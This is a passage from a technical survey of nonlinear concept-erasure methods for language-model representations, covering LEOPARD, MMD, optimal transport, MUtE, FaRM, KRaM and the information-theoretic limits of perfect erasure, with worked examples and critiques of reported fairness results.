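The recognition gap fell by more than half in every case. On Dial-Mention, DP almost vanished, as independence would imply. On the biographies, DP fell by only 28% for BERT and 41% for DeepSeek. Sampling noise alone should produce a DP of roughly 0.001 on a test set of tens of thousands of biographies, so the predicted occupations still depended on gender.

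The remaining dependence may be substantial. If the average gives all 28 occupations equal weight, a DP of 0.0147 means that an adversary who sees only the predicted occupation could tell men from women with about 60% accuracy in a balanced group. This is hard to reconcile with probes at chance. The fairness figures may come from an earlier round, before erasure was complete.

### Limits of the method

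Zero HSIC implies independence, but training does not force the HSIC to zero because the loss balances reducing dependence on the concept against preserving other information. In the supervised variant, a gain in HSIC with the task labels can offset an increase four times as large in HSIC with gender. The optimization is also not convex, and Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Their evidence for full erasure therefore comes from probes.

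The approximation weakens the theory further because a kernel with 1,500 random waves is not characteristic. Different distributions can have the same 1,500 averages. Akbari and colleagues also warn that if the network trains for too long before erasure begins, its output can become too complex for smooth witness functions to constrain. The section "What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries" discusses what HSIC can detect from a finite sample.

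The terms meant to preserve information have a separate problem, because Simai and colleagues prove that a high HSIC between the output and the original does not imply high mutual information. HSIC can also be low when no information is lost. Multiplying the output by a small positive number keeps its information intact but moves all points closer together, which brings their Gaussian kernel values near 1 and the HSIC near zero. For example, if X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the output is aX, and γ = 1/4, then the HSIC is 0.100 for a = 1 and 0.0016 for a = 0.1, although X can be recovered exactly from the output in both cases.

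Obliviator rescales each output vector, which blocks this distortion, but Simai and colleagues note that the two objectives are still not equivalent. HSIC gives more weight to patterns that suit the kernel and its bandwidth, so maximizing it can favor a few prominent patterns over many faint ones that together carry more information. This weakness led Akbari and colleagues to add the terms for X and Xᵢ.

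Obliviator's output also cannot directly replace the original vector inside a language model, because its number of coordinates depends on how many directions pass the eigenvalue threshold. At one stage on fine-tuned BERT, when gender accuracy was around 60% and occupation accuracy around 85%, the output had three coordinates, down from 768. Avitan and colleagues note that this rules out experiments such as activation patching, in which researchers replace a vector partway through a model's computation and observe how the output changes. It is a smaller obstacle for people who publish representations or train a new classifier on them, for example to rank job candidates.

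## Making the concept classes' distributions match by projection

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, multiplies each representation by a single matrix. Unlike Obliviator, it returns a vector with the same number of dimensions as the original. Both methods aim for independence, which requires the representations of women's and men's biographies to have the same distribution after erasure.

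*Distribution matching* makes this condition the training objective. Akbari and colleagues explain that the two classes' distributions must coincide because an eraser is a deterministic function, and an adversary may be able to reverse one that only mixes the classes' points together. A map that sends every point to zero also makes the distributions coincide, so a method needs a restricted set of maps as well as a distance between distributions.

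### Maximum mean discrepancy

LEOPARD measures the distance with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in average value that any function f of norm at most 1 in a kernel's RKHS can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)],

where X follows P and Y follows Q. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) also gives the form that programs use, which needs only kernel values:

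MMD²(P, Q) = E[κ(X, X′)] + E[κ(Y, Y′)] − 2E[κ(X, Y)].

X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. The formula compares the similarity of points within each class with their similarity across classes. It equals the squared distance between the classes' mean features, so with a characteristic kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

In the previous section's four-point example, the average kernel value is 0.684 within class A, 0.500 within class B and 0.193 between the classes, so MMD² is 0.684 + 0.500 − 2 · 0.193 = 0.798. By that section's formula, HSIC is 2p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the frequency of one class. Here p = 1/2, so HSIC is 0.798/8 ≈ 0.100, as found earlier.

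On a given data set the factor is constant, so the same eraser scores best on both measures, but their scales differ. When one value of the concept occurs in only 10% of the data, the factor is 0.016, and an HSIC penalty with the same weight is about eight times weaker than on a balanced concept.

Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, prove more generally that, for any number of concept values, HSIC is a weighted sum of the squared MMDs between pairs of classes, with weights that depend on the class frequencies. LEOPARD sums over the pairs with equal weights.

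### How LEOPARD learns its projection

LEOPARD splits the d-dimensional representation space into a subspace of r dimensions to keep and a perpendicular one to delete. The eraser is r(x) = Px, with P = UUᵀ, where U is a d × r matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Training minimizes

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + Σ MMD²(class i, class j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes after projection. The first term keeps U close to a true projection. Without it, the optimizer could lower the MMD by shrinking all the points toward zero.

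Because that term only encourages the right shape, P is not exactly a projection at the end of training. LEOPARD then replaces P with the nearest projection, built from the r leading eigenvectors of UUᵀ. Saillenfest and Lemberger prove that the first term, without its weight γ, equals the squared distance from P to this projection, so its final value measures how much the replacement changes P.

Estimating the MMD requires the distances between all pairs of examples in a training batch. For BERT representations of the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of 8,192 examples. Their kernel is the sum of five Gaussian kernels, though two would have worked almost as well. The five bandwidths range from one eighth to twice the typical distance between points, so there is no single bandwidth to tune.

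The method needs a concept label for every training example but no task labels. Once it has fitted P, it needs no labels, unlike QLEACE.

A *cascaded* version first applies an orthogonal-projection form of LEACE, then trains LEOPARD in the remaining dimensions. In theory, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel already captures differences in means, but in practice training left strong linear signals behind. This is probably because a shift along one direction hardly changes the distances between points in hundreds of dimensions, so it adds little to the MMD even when the concept can be predicted from it.

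### Why a projection and not a neural network

Saillenfest and Lemberger mainly argue against FaRM and KRaM, the rate-distortion methods of the next section, which train neural networks as erasers. Erasure has to destroy information, so an eraser should not be invertible. They argue that these networks start out invertible and training makes them only nearly non-invertible, so an adversary might recover the concept from the small differences that remain. A projection of rank r < d is non-invertible by design. They also worry that a flexible nonlinear map distorts information unrelated to the concept, whereas an orthogonal projection keeps the geometry of the space it retains and cannot collapse everything to a point.

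Their measurements partly support this. On the biographies, FaRM's output still spans 759 of 768 dimensions and KRaM's spans 593. But a curved map can merge two classes and still fill the whole space, so spanning many dimensions is not in itself a fault. A map can also be non-invertible without erasing the concept. LEACE deletes one direction, and their probe still predicts gender from its output with 98.6% accuracy. "What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries" explains how a projection can preserve information that it seems to delete.

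The claim about geometry also needs a qualification, because a projection preserves distances only within the subspace it keeps. Two points that differ only in the deleted directions become the same point.

Using a projection assumes that a concept occupies its own subspace. The two rings violate this assumption completely. On them, LEOPARD, like ALF-QLEACE, can only delete an arbitrary direction, and an adversary still predicts the concept correctly for 89% of points.

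### Leakage and utility as the rank falls

The rank r sets the balance between erasure and utility. If a projection makes the classes' distributions match, deleting one more direction keeps them matched. Lowering r therefore never raises the lowest possible leakage or the highest possible utility.

The table shows this for gender in the BERT biographies. Before erasure, a neural network probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Occupation accuracy before erasure was 80.0%.

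| Dimensions kept | Standard: gender | Standard: occupation | Cascaded: gender | Cascaded: occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 90.1% | 78.2% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 88.2% | 77.4% | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 82.1% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 69.0% | 67.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Applying LEACE before the projection makes a large difference. Keeping 350 dimensions after LEACE leaks slightly less gender information than keeping 50 without it, and occupation accuracy is almost five points higher. Below about 150 dimensions, further cuts reduce occupation accuracy much more than gender accuracy. Going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowers occupation accuracy by 11.4 points and gender accuracy by 1.8.

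FaRM reached 58.8% accuracy on gender and 55.6% on occupation, while KRaM reached 56.4% and 51.4%. Cascaded LEOPARD at rank 150 outperformed both methods on both measures. LEACE kept nearly all the occupation accuracy (79.8%), but a nonlinear probe could still recover almost all the gender information.

Batch size matters too. At rank 200, training on batches of 512 examples instead of 8,192 raised gender accuracy from 57.3% to 65.3% and occupation accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7%. Rank 300 with the large batches did better on both measures, with lower gender accuracy (63.1%) and higher occupation accuracy (71.7%).

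Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender, labeled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral, from GloVe vectors. After erasure by cascaded LEOPARD with 125 of 300 dimensions, a probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 51.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probe accuracy was 52.7% after FaRM, 53.7% after KRaM and 96.3% after LEACE. LEOPARD also preserved word similarities better than the two neural methods, FaRM and KRaM. The correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with LEOPARD, 0.57 with FaRM and 0.58 with KRaM.

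On tweets, the neural methods FaRM and KRaM removed more information about race than LEOPARD while preserving sentiment better. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased race from DeepMoji representations, tuned for predicting sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. With 75 dimensions, LEOPARD kept sentiment accuracy at a similar level (73.5%), but the probe still identified race 73.3% of the time. With 15 dimensions, race accuracy fell to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker results to the limits of linear maps when a network encodes a concept nonlinearly, and they suggest combining the matching objective with a nonlinear eraser.

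### How far to trust the probes

All of these leakage figures come from one kind of probe, the neural network from the scikit-learn library, trained for at most 20 passes through the data. Akbari and colleagues found that such a network can score at chance even when an SVM still recovers the concept.

LEOPARD's own fairness results suggest that the probe missed some gender information. Demographic parity, summed here over the 28 occupations instead of averaged, was 0.57 before erasure and still 0.29 at rank 50. As with Obliviator, gender can therefore still be guessed from the predicted occupations alone, with about 57% accuracy in a balanced group, although the probe scored only 0.6 points above the chance level.

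The second measure of leakage, *minimum description length* (MDL), is hard to interpret. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the concept labels with a probe's help, and a higher value is supposed to mean better erasure. For 100,000 biographies, a sender who ignored the representation and gave each gender a probability of one half would need 100 kilobits. The MDL is 237 kilobits after FaRM and 193.5 after cascaded LEOPARD at rank 50. Values above 100 kilobits mean that the probe was confidently wrong, probably because it overfitted, so FaRM's higher value does not show that it removed more information.

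### Matching inside an autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) used distribution matching before LEOPARD. It trains an encoder network to turn an input and its concept label into a new vector, and a decoder to rebuild the input from that vector and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the vector does not need to contain the concept. Information about the concept can still leak into the vector, especially when the concept correlates with the task, so the training loss includes the MMD between the classes' vectors. For concepts with more than two values, the loss compares each class with the whole data set.

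This method requires more labels than LEOPARD. The encoder needs the concept value of every input, including new ones. Task labels are optional, but Louizos and colleagues recommend them when the concept and the task correlate, since the vectors may otherwise lose information needed for the task.

They tested the method on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. A logistic regression's accuracy at identifying the direction fell from 96.1% to 56.5%, still well above the 20% expected from random guessing, while accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to 84.6%. Lopez and colleagues replaced the MMD with HSIC, which can use the exact angle of the light instead of five groups. A random forest's average error in estimating the angle grew from 23.6 to 36.2 degrees, so the vectors revealed less about the angle. LEOPARD cannot use the exact angle because its loss needs separate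 classes.

### Transporting the classes to a common distribution

Optimal transport makes the classes' distributions equal by moving the points of each class. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) uses it to repair data before anyone trains a classifier on them. In one dimension with equally weighted groups, a woman at the 30th percentile among women and a man at the 30th percentile among men both receive the average of their two old values. Once every percentile has been moved this way, the two groups have the same distribution. In more dimensions, the target is the Wasserstein barycenter, of which the common Gaussian in QLEACE is a special case.

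The repair needs no task labels, but it needs the protected attribute of every person whose data it edits. It also needs enough examples to estimate each group's entire distribution, which is much harder in 768 dimensions than in one. If the estimate is poor, a map that depends on the concept label can add information about the concept, as QLEACE did with images. Algorithms for finding barycenters keep improving. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compared several on fairness data sets and found that most made classifiers fairer.

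*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) replaces the projection with a method of this kind. It uses each class's own statistics to repeatedly rotate the data and reshape each coordinate until every class approximately follows the same standard Gaussian distribution. Each class's map is invertible, but the complete eraser is not, because points from different classes can land in the same place. The method is therefore consistent with the earlier argument for LEOPARD. No information within a class needs to be lost, an idea developed in "How much information can survive perfect erasure".

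MUtE uses true labels for fitting, but for new data it relies on a classifier that predicts the concept. Every misclassified point goes through the wrong map. On the BERT biographies, the probe's accuracy on gender fell to 53.2%, and occupation accuracy was 70.2%. LEOPARD kept about the same occupation accuracy only at rank 250, where the probe's gender accuracy was still 59.7%.

Here too, the fairness results show leakage that the probe did not detect. Demographic parity after MUtE was 0.391, so one could guess gender correctly from the predicted occupations alone about 60% of the time in a balanced group.

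## Spreading out similar examples: rate-distortion erasure

FaRM and KRaM, the two neural erasers that LEOPARD outperformed on the biographies, push apart examples that share a concept value, so that the women's biographies, for example, no longer occupy a region of their own. They do not compare the classes' distributions directly. Both use the *rate-distortion function*, from data compression theory, to measure how spread out a set of vectors is.

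### Bits per vector

The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits per vector that an encoder needs if a decoder is to recover the vectors to within a chosen error ε. A tight cluster needs few bits because its vectors resemble one another. For n vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, each with d coordinates, the function is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) · ZᵀZ),

where the rows of Z are the vectors. The entries of ZᵀZ/n are the second moments, the average products of pairs of coordinates. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, also apply the formula to real representations, for which it is a tight bound on the number of bits.

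For example, let d = 2 and ε = 0.5, so that d/ε² = 8. A compact set contains the points (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), both of length 1. The square of the first coordinate averages 0.92, the square of the second averages 0.08, and the product of the two coordinates averages 0. A spread-out set contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the squares of each coordinate average 0.5.

| Set | Determinant | Bits per vector |
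|---|---|---|
| Compact | (1 + 8 · 0.92)(1 + 8 · 0.08) ≈ 13.6 | 1.88 |
| Spread out | (1 + 8 · 0.5)² = 25 | 2.32 |

No set of unit vectors in two dimensions has a higher rate than 2.32 bits, because the two averages always add up to 1 and the determinant is largest when they are equal.

### FaRM

FaRM, short for Fairness-aware Rate Maximization, is the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi. It trains a neural network to maximize

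Rᶜ(Z) + R(Z),

where Z is the network's output and the class rate Rᶜ is the average of the rates inside each concept class, weighted by class size. Raising the class rate spreads out the members of each class. The total rate R is there to preserve other information. The network scales all outputs to the same length, since it could otherwise raise both rates by making the vectors longer.

Suppose class A is the compact set above, and class B contains (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96). Each class has a rate of 1.88 bits, and the four points together have the maximum rate of 2.32 bits, so the network can improve the objective only by spreading out each class. If it spreads both classes over the four points of the spread-out set, each class's rate rises to 2.32 bits and the classes coincide.

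Classifiers can use the same two rates for the opposite purpose. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) describes an objective that raises the total rate and lowers the class rate, which compresses each class into its own region.

FaRM needs no task labels, but a variant uses them to fine-tune BERT. It adds a small multiple of Rᶜ − R to the task objective, so training now penalizes the total rate and pulls the classes toward each other. On tweets, this variant reduced a probe's score for race to within 0.3 points of the majority baseline. On the biographies, it lowered the probe's margin over the baseline for gender only from 8.3 to 7.4 points, while the margin was 3.1 with the adversarial method AdS.

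Without task labels, FaRM removed much more gender information from the biographies but also much of the information about occupation.

| Data and measure | Original | INLP | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: gender accuracy | 100.0% | 86.3% | 53.9% |
| BERT biographies: gender accuracy | 99.6% | 94.9% | 55.6% |
| BERT biographies: occupation accuracy | 80.9% | 77.8% | 55.8% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right for 53.9% of the biographies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the loss of occupation accuracy to the correlation between gender and occupation. This correlation makes some loss unavoidable (see "How much information can survive perfect erasure"), but later methods erased gender with a far smaller loss than the 25 points here.

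Another possible explanation is the objective itself, because the total rate measures how widely the outputs spread, regardless of which input produced each output. Random vectors of the right length would score close to the maximum on both terms. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that a shallower network or shorter training kept occupation accuracy high but left considerable gender leakage.

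### KRaM

FaRM requires a concept with separate classes. A quantity such as the share of a town's residents who belong to a minority has none, and dividing it into bins discards information. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, avoid the bins with a kernel over the concept labels. Their method, KRaM, uses the rate

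R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) · (ZZᵀ ⊙ K)).

The matrix ZZᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of examples, and ⊙ multiplies it entry by entry with the kernel matrix K. An entry of K is 1 when two examples have the same concept value and falls toward 0 as their values move apart. Two similar examples therefore lower the rate only if their concept values are also similar, and KRaM raises the rate by making such examples dissimilar.

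For a categorical concept, K contains only ones and zeros, and the rate becomes a sum with one term per class. For continuous and vector-valued concepts, KRaM uses a Gaussian kernel on the labels.

KRaM also tries to hold the total rate at b, the rate of the original representations. Its network maximizes

R(Z | K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tried to enforce R(Z) = b exactly, but this hindered the spreading.

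### What goes wrong without the constraint

With no limit on the total rate, the classes can spread out without mixing. When K contains only ones and zeros, rotating all the points of one class leaves R(Z | K) unchanged, so maximizing this term does not bring the classes together. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that R(Z | K) is never smaller than R(Z), and on synthetic data they found that maximizing R(Z | K) alone also raised R(Z). When the whole space expands this way, a curved boundary can still separate the classes.

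R(Z | K) is highest when all n vectors are perpendicular to one another, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. A linear classifier can then fit any set of labels on those examples perfectly.

Minimizing the total rate causes the opposite problem. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi maximized Rᶜ − R on the GloVe vectors without a task. Gender accuracy fell to 49.8%, but the 300-dimensional vectors collapsed into two dimensions. The difference Rᶜ − R is at most zero, and it reaches zero both when the two classes spread over the same points and when every vector is identical. Maximizing it therefore does not distinguish erasure from the destruction of all information.

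Holding the total rate constant prevents both the expansion and the collapse. In the two-dimensional example, moving both classes onto the four spread-out points raises R(Z | K) from 2.62 to 3.17 bits, while the total rate stays at 2.32. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues raised the target total rate for GloVe vectors, the vectors kept more of their original neighbors, but a probe also recovered gender more accurately.

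### Religion, crime statistics and other concepts

The main test of a vector-valued concept used the Jigsaw data set of online comments. Annotators had scored each comment for references to six religious categories: Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues obtained representations from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 and trained the eraser on about 72,000 comments. KRaM increased the probe's squared error in predicting the religion scores by up to 76% more than the best competing method, and accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. When they erased eight scores for gender and sexual orientation, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.1%.

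These small drops offer limited reassurance because toxic comments are a minority in the Jigsaw data. A classifier that always answers "not toxic" would also be right most of the time, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not report that baseline's accuracy. The religion scores may also still be predictable, even though the error in predicting them is higher than with a competing method.

They tested continuous concepts on two data sets. The first is synthetic. Its concept is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which sets both the mean and the variance of a 100-dimensional Gaussian vector. The second describes 1,994 communities in the United States. Its concept is the share of African-American residents, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. The table gives the probe's mean squared error. Successful erasure should raise the error on the concept but not on the crime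 rate.

| Method | Synthetic concept | Share of residents | Crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| INLP with binned labels | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| FaRM with binned labels | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| Random vectors | 0.174 | 0.251 | 0.211 |

The synthetic results do not support Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that KRaM prevents leakage best. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, and INLP had already raised the probe's error to that level. A higher error means that the probe did worse than a constant guess, probably because it overfitted, as it must have done on the random vectors.

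INLP also preserved more of the data's structure than KRaM. The *alignment score* measures the fraction of a point's nearest neighbors that remain its neighbors after erasure, counting half of the data set as neighbors. Random vectors score 0.5 and unchanged ones score 1. On the synthetic data, INLP scored 0.85 and KRaM scored 0.67.

On categorical concepts, KRaM performed about as well as FaRM. Classifiers predicted gender from GloVe embeddings with 52.6% accuracy after KRaM and 53.9% after FaRM. On tweets, the two methods removed race about equally well, but sentiment accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with KRaM and to 74.8% with FaRM.

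KRaM did have an advantage over methods that estimate mutual information directly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained erasers to maximize the estimated information in the erased vector about the original vector, minus the estimated information about gender. The KNIFE estimator reduced gender-prediction accuracy on GloVe to 50.2%, but the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.10. With KRaM, the correlation fell to 0.48.

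### Why spread-out classes can still be separable

The total rate R and FaRM's class rate Rᶜ depend on the data only through second moments. Because the log-determinant is concave, Rᶜ equals R exactly when all classes have the same second moments. Guarding against quadratic classifiers also requires the classes to have equal means.

Replacing a vector z with −z changes neither rate, because the products of its coordinates stay the same. Let class A contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let class B contain (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each class has the maximum rate of 2.32 bits, and so do the four points together. FaRM's objective is therefore at its maximum, and KRaM's is as high as when the classes coincide. Yet the linear rule "A if x₁ + x₂ is positive" classifies all four points correctly.

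Continuous concepts have the same problem. Flipping the sign of an example's vector multiplies one row and the matching column of ZZᵀ ⊙ K by −1, which leaves the determinant unchanged for any kernel. A network could flip every vector whose concept value is above the median without changing KRaM's objective.

Equal means would not be enough either. Let class A contain the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and class B the four points (±0.71, ±0.71). The classes share their means and covariances, and all the rates are at their maximum, but x₁x₂ still distinguishes the classes because it is zero for every A point and about ±0.5 for every B point.

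The FaRM and KRaM objectives do not favor complete erasure over these arrangements, whereas HSIC and MMD with a characteristic kernel do. Whether FaRM or KRaM erases a concept therefore depends on which solution training reaches, and erasure can be checked only with probes.

### Later tests

Stronger probes recovered much more information about race after FaRM than the original experiments suggested. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had measured race leakage of 0.2 points on Dial-Sentiment and 0.3 points on Dial-Mention with fine-tuned BERT. When Akbari and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT, every method except Obliviator, including FaRM, left at least 13 and 12 points. The comparison is approximate because the original figures are differences in F1 score, a measure related to accuracy, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in measures.

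Results also varied between language models. On BERT, both methods left some gender information in the biographies, while on GPT-2 they lost almost all the information about occupation. On Llama 3.2, KRaM removed somewhat more gender information than on BERT but still not all of it, and FaRM performed about the same. On DeepSeek-LLM, KRaM removed more gender information than on Llama but lost more accuracy on occupations. At their smaller batch size, FaRM took about 9 minutes to run on the biographies and KRaM about 55, compared with 8 minutes for the unsupervised version of Obliviator on frozen BERT.

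The fairness results raise further doubts. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that FaRM reduced the demographic parity gap on the biographies, summed over the 28 occupations, from 1.68 to 0.14. The starting value is implausible, since it would mean that in a balanced group, one could correctly guess a person's gender from the predicted occupation alone about 92% of the time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses the same formula and reports a gap of 0.57 before erasure, 0.33 after FaRM and 0.28 after KRaM. Such guesses would then still be right about 58% of the time after FaRM and 57% after KRaM.

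## How much information can survive perfect erasure

FaRM reduced occupation accuracy on the biographies by 25 points, and nearly every method so far has lost some useful information. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculated how much of that loss no eraser could avoid. They look for the eraser r that solves

maximize I(r(X); X) subject to I(r(X); Z) = 0.

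Simai and colleagues also adopted this ideal, with X as the original representation and Z as the concept. The eraser receives only X, so it needs no concept labels for new inputs, and it may use randomness.

### The bound

The output r(X) depends on the concept only through X. Someone who knows X therefore learns nothing more about r(X) from the concept, so I(r(X); X) = I(r(X); X, Z). The chain rule for mutual information splits this quantity in two:

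I(r(X); X) = I(r(X); Z) + I(r(X); X | Z).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The other term is what the output reveals about X to someone who already knows the concept value. It cannot exceed that person's remaining uncertainty about X, which is the conditional entropy H(X | Z), so

I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z).

Chowdhury and colleagues write the concept Z as A and the bound as H(X | A). Since H(X | Z) = H(X) − I(X; Z), perfect erasure removes at least as many bits as the representation contained about the concept. For a concept with two values, such as gender, this minimum loss is at most one bit. If all 15,000 gendered words in the GloVe data were equally likely, a word vector would contain 13.87 bits, and 12.87 of them could survive erasure.

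An eraser reaches the bound when the erased vector and the concept value together determine the original vector. In that case, erasure loses no information that distinguishes members of the same class. QLEACE reaches the bound on the two rings, because a point's angle and ring together determine its position.

### Four points

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the bound with four equally likely points, two in each class. The numbers −1, 1, −3 and 3 from the section on HSIC fit this description, and replacing each one by its sign is a perfect eraser:

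| Original | Class | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A | z₁ |
| 1 | A | z₂ |
| −3 | B | z₁ |
| 3 | B | z₂ |

Erasure removes the concept bit, one of the original two bits. The remaining bit equals H(X | Z), so no perfect eraser could keep more. In a two-dimensional version of the example, LEACE leaves all four points distinct, and a curved boundary can still separate the classes.

### The erasure funnel

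An application may tolerate some leakage in exchange for more utility. The *erasure funnel* ε(u) is the smallest leakage I(r(X); Z) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about X. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) introduced it under the name *privacy funnel*, and *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) contains a proof that

max{0, u − H(X | Z)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X; Z) / H(X).

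The lower bound follows from the chain rule above. At most H(X | Z) of an output's u bits about X can describe differences within the classes, so the rest must be about the concept. A crude eraser achieves the upper bound by releasing the original vector with probability u / H(X) and a blank symbol otherwise, which reduces utility and leakage in the same proportion.

In the four-point example, the crude eraser keeps one bit of utility by releasing the original point half the time, but it leaks half a bit about the class. The map in the table also keeps one bit and leaks nothing about the class.

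The minimum leakage can lie on either edge of the funnel. If the representation consists of the concept and a second, independent part, an eraser can release only the second part and reach the lower edge. If the representation is a function of the concept, all the information it reveals is about the concept, so the minimum follows the upper edge. In general, the upper edge is only an upper bound on the minimum leakage for partial erasure, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as the minimum itself.

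### One-to-one maps

Chowdhury and colleagues call their erasers *perfect erasure functions* (PEFs). The simplest kind works when the class distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that every class has the same list of probabilities, in any order. Their slides show three classes, each with four points that have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in different orders. The eraser sends each class's 0.1 point to one output, each class's 0.2 point to another, and so on.

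Every class then has the same output distribution, so the output is independent of the concept. Within a class, no two points share an output, so the output and the class together identify the original point. The output carries 1.85 bits, equal to H(X | Z).

The eraser can pair points with equal probabilities in any way. If every point in every class is equally likely, any random one-to-one assignment is a perfect erasure function.

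### Couplings for unequal classes

Suppose instead that two classes are equally common, but the two points of class A have probabilities ½ and ½, while those of class B have ⅓ and ⅔. No one-to-one maps can give both classes the same output distribution. Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common output distribution Q and use a *coupling* for each class, a joint distribution of original points and outputs whose marginals are the class distribution and Q. The eraser draws each output at random from the coupling's distribution conditional on the original point.

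If Q is (½, ½), class A keeps its one-to-one map. In class B, the point with probability ⅓ always goes to the second output, while the point with probability ⅔ goes to the first output with probability ¾ and to the second with probability ¼. Each output then has probability ½ in both classes, so erasure is perfect. The output carries 0.73 bits of information about the original, below the bound of 0.96 bits.

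Many couplings have the same marginals, and some preserve more information than others. For a class distribution P, the information kept within the class is

H(P) + H(Q) − H(P, Q),

so the best choice is the *minimum-entropy coupling*, the one with the smallest joint entropy H(P, Q). Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Chowdhury and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly pairs the largest remaining probabilities of P and Q. For two distributions, the joint entropy it finds is always within 0.53 bits of the minimum, as Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023) report in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*.

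They also have to choose Q, which should maximize

H(Q) − Σᵢ pᵢ · H_min(Pᵢ, Q),

where pᵢ is the frequency of class i and H_min the entropy of the best coupling. They try each class's own distribution as Q, and they also run Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to a few evaluations of the objective and uses it to pick the next candidate. Neither approach guarantees the best Q, and the class distributions often did better than the optimizer's choice. An alternative based on gradient descent worked on small synthetic problems but was too expensive for large ones.

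These approximations reduce only utility, because even a poor coupling with the right marginals gives every class the same output distribution Q and so hides the concept completely.

### The bound is reachable for unequal classes too

Chowdhury and colleagues state that an eraser can reach H(X | Z) only if the class distributions are permutations of each other. Their proof assumes a deterministic eraser, although their own couplings are random. With three outputs instead of two, a random eraser reaches the bound in the example above:

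| Output | Probability in both classes | Original if class A | Original if class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | ⅓ | first ½ point | ⅓ point |
| z₂ | ⅙ | first ½ point | ⅔ point |
| z₃ | ½ | second ½ point | ⅔ point |

The eraser splits the first point of class A between z₁ and z₂, and the ⅔ point of class B between z₂ and z₃. The output has the same distribution in both classes. The output and the class together always identify the original point, so the output keeps the full 0.96 bits. This Q also maximizes the objective that Chowdhury and colleagues optimized, so a search that allowed more outputs than a class has points could have found it.

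The construction works for any finite classes. It lays each class's probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and starts a new output wherever any class moves on to its next point. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off…*, prove the general result that, if the input determines the concept, the most information that can survive perfect erasure is exactly H(X | Z). Allowing ε bits of leakage raises this maximum to H(X | Z) + ε, so the funnel follows its lower edge throughout. The shortfall that Chowdhury and colleagues found for unequal classes comes from their method, not from a fundamental limit.

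### Synthetic points, word vectors and online comments

Estimating mutual information is hard in high dimensions, so Chowdhury and colleagues first tested PEFs on synthetic data. They drew a finite set of three-dimensional points for each of two classes, assigned probabilities to the points, and sampled 10,000 representations per class. They estimated utility by training a neural network to identify the original point from the erased one, and leakage by training another to identify the class from the erased point. Both estimates are lower bounds on the mutual information.

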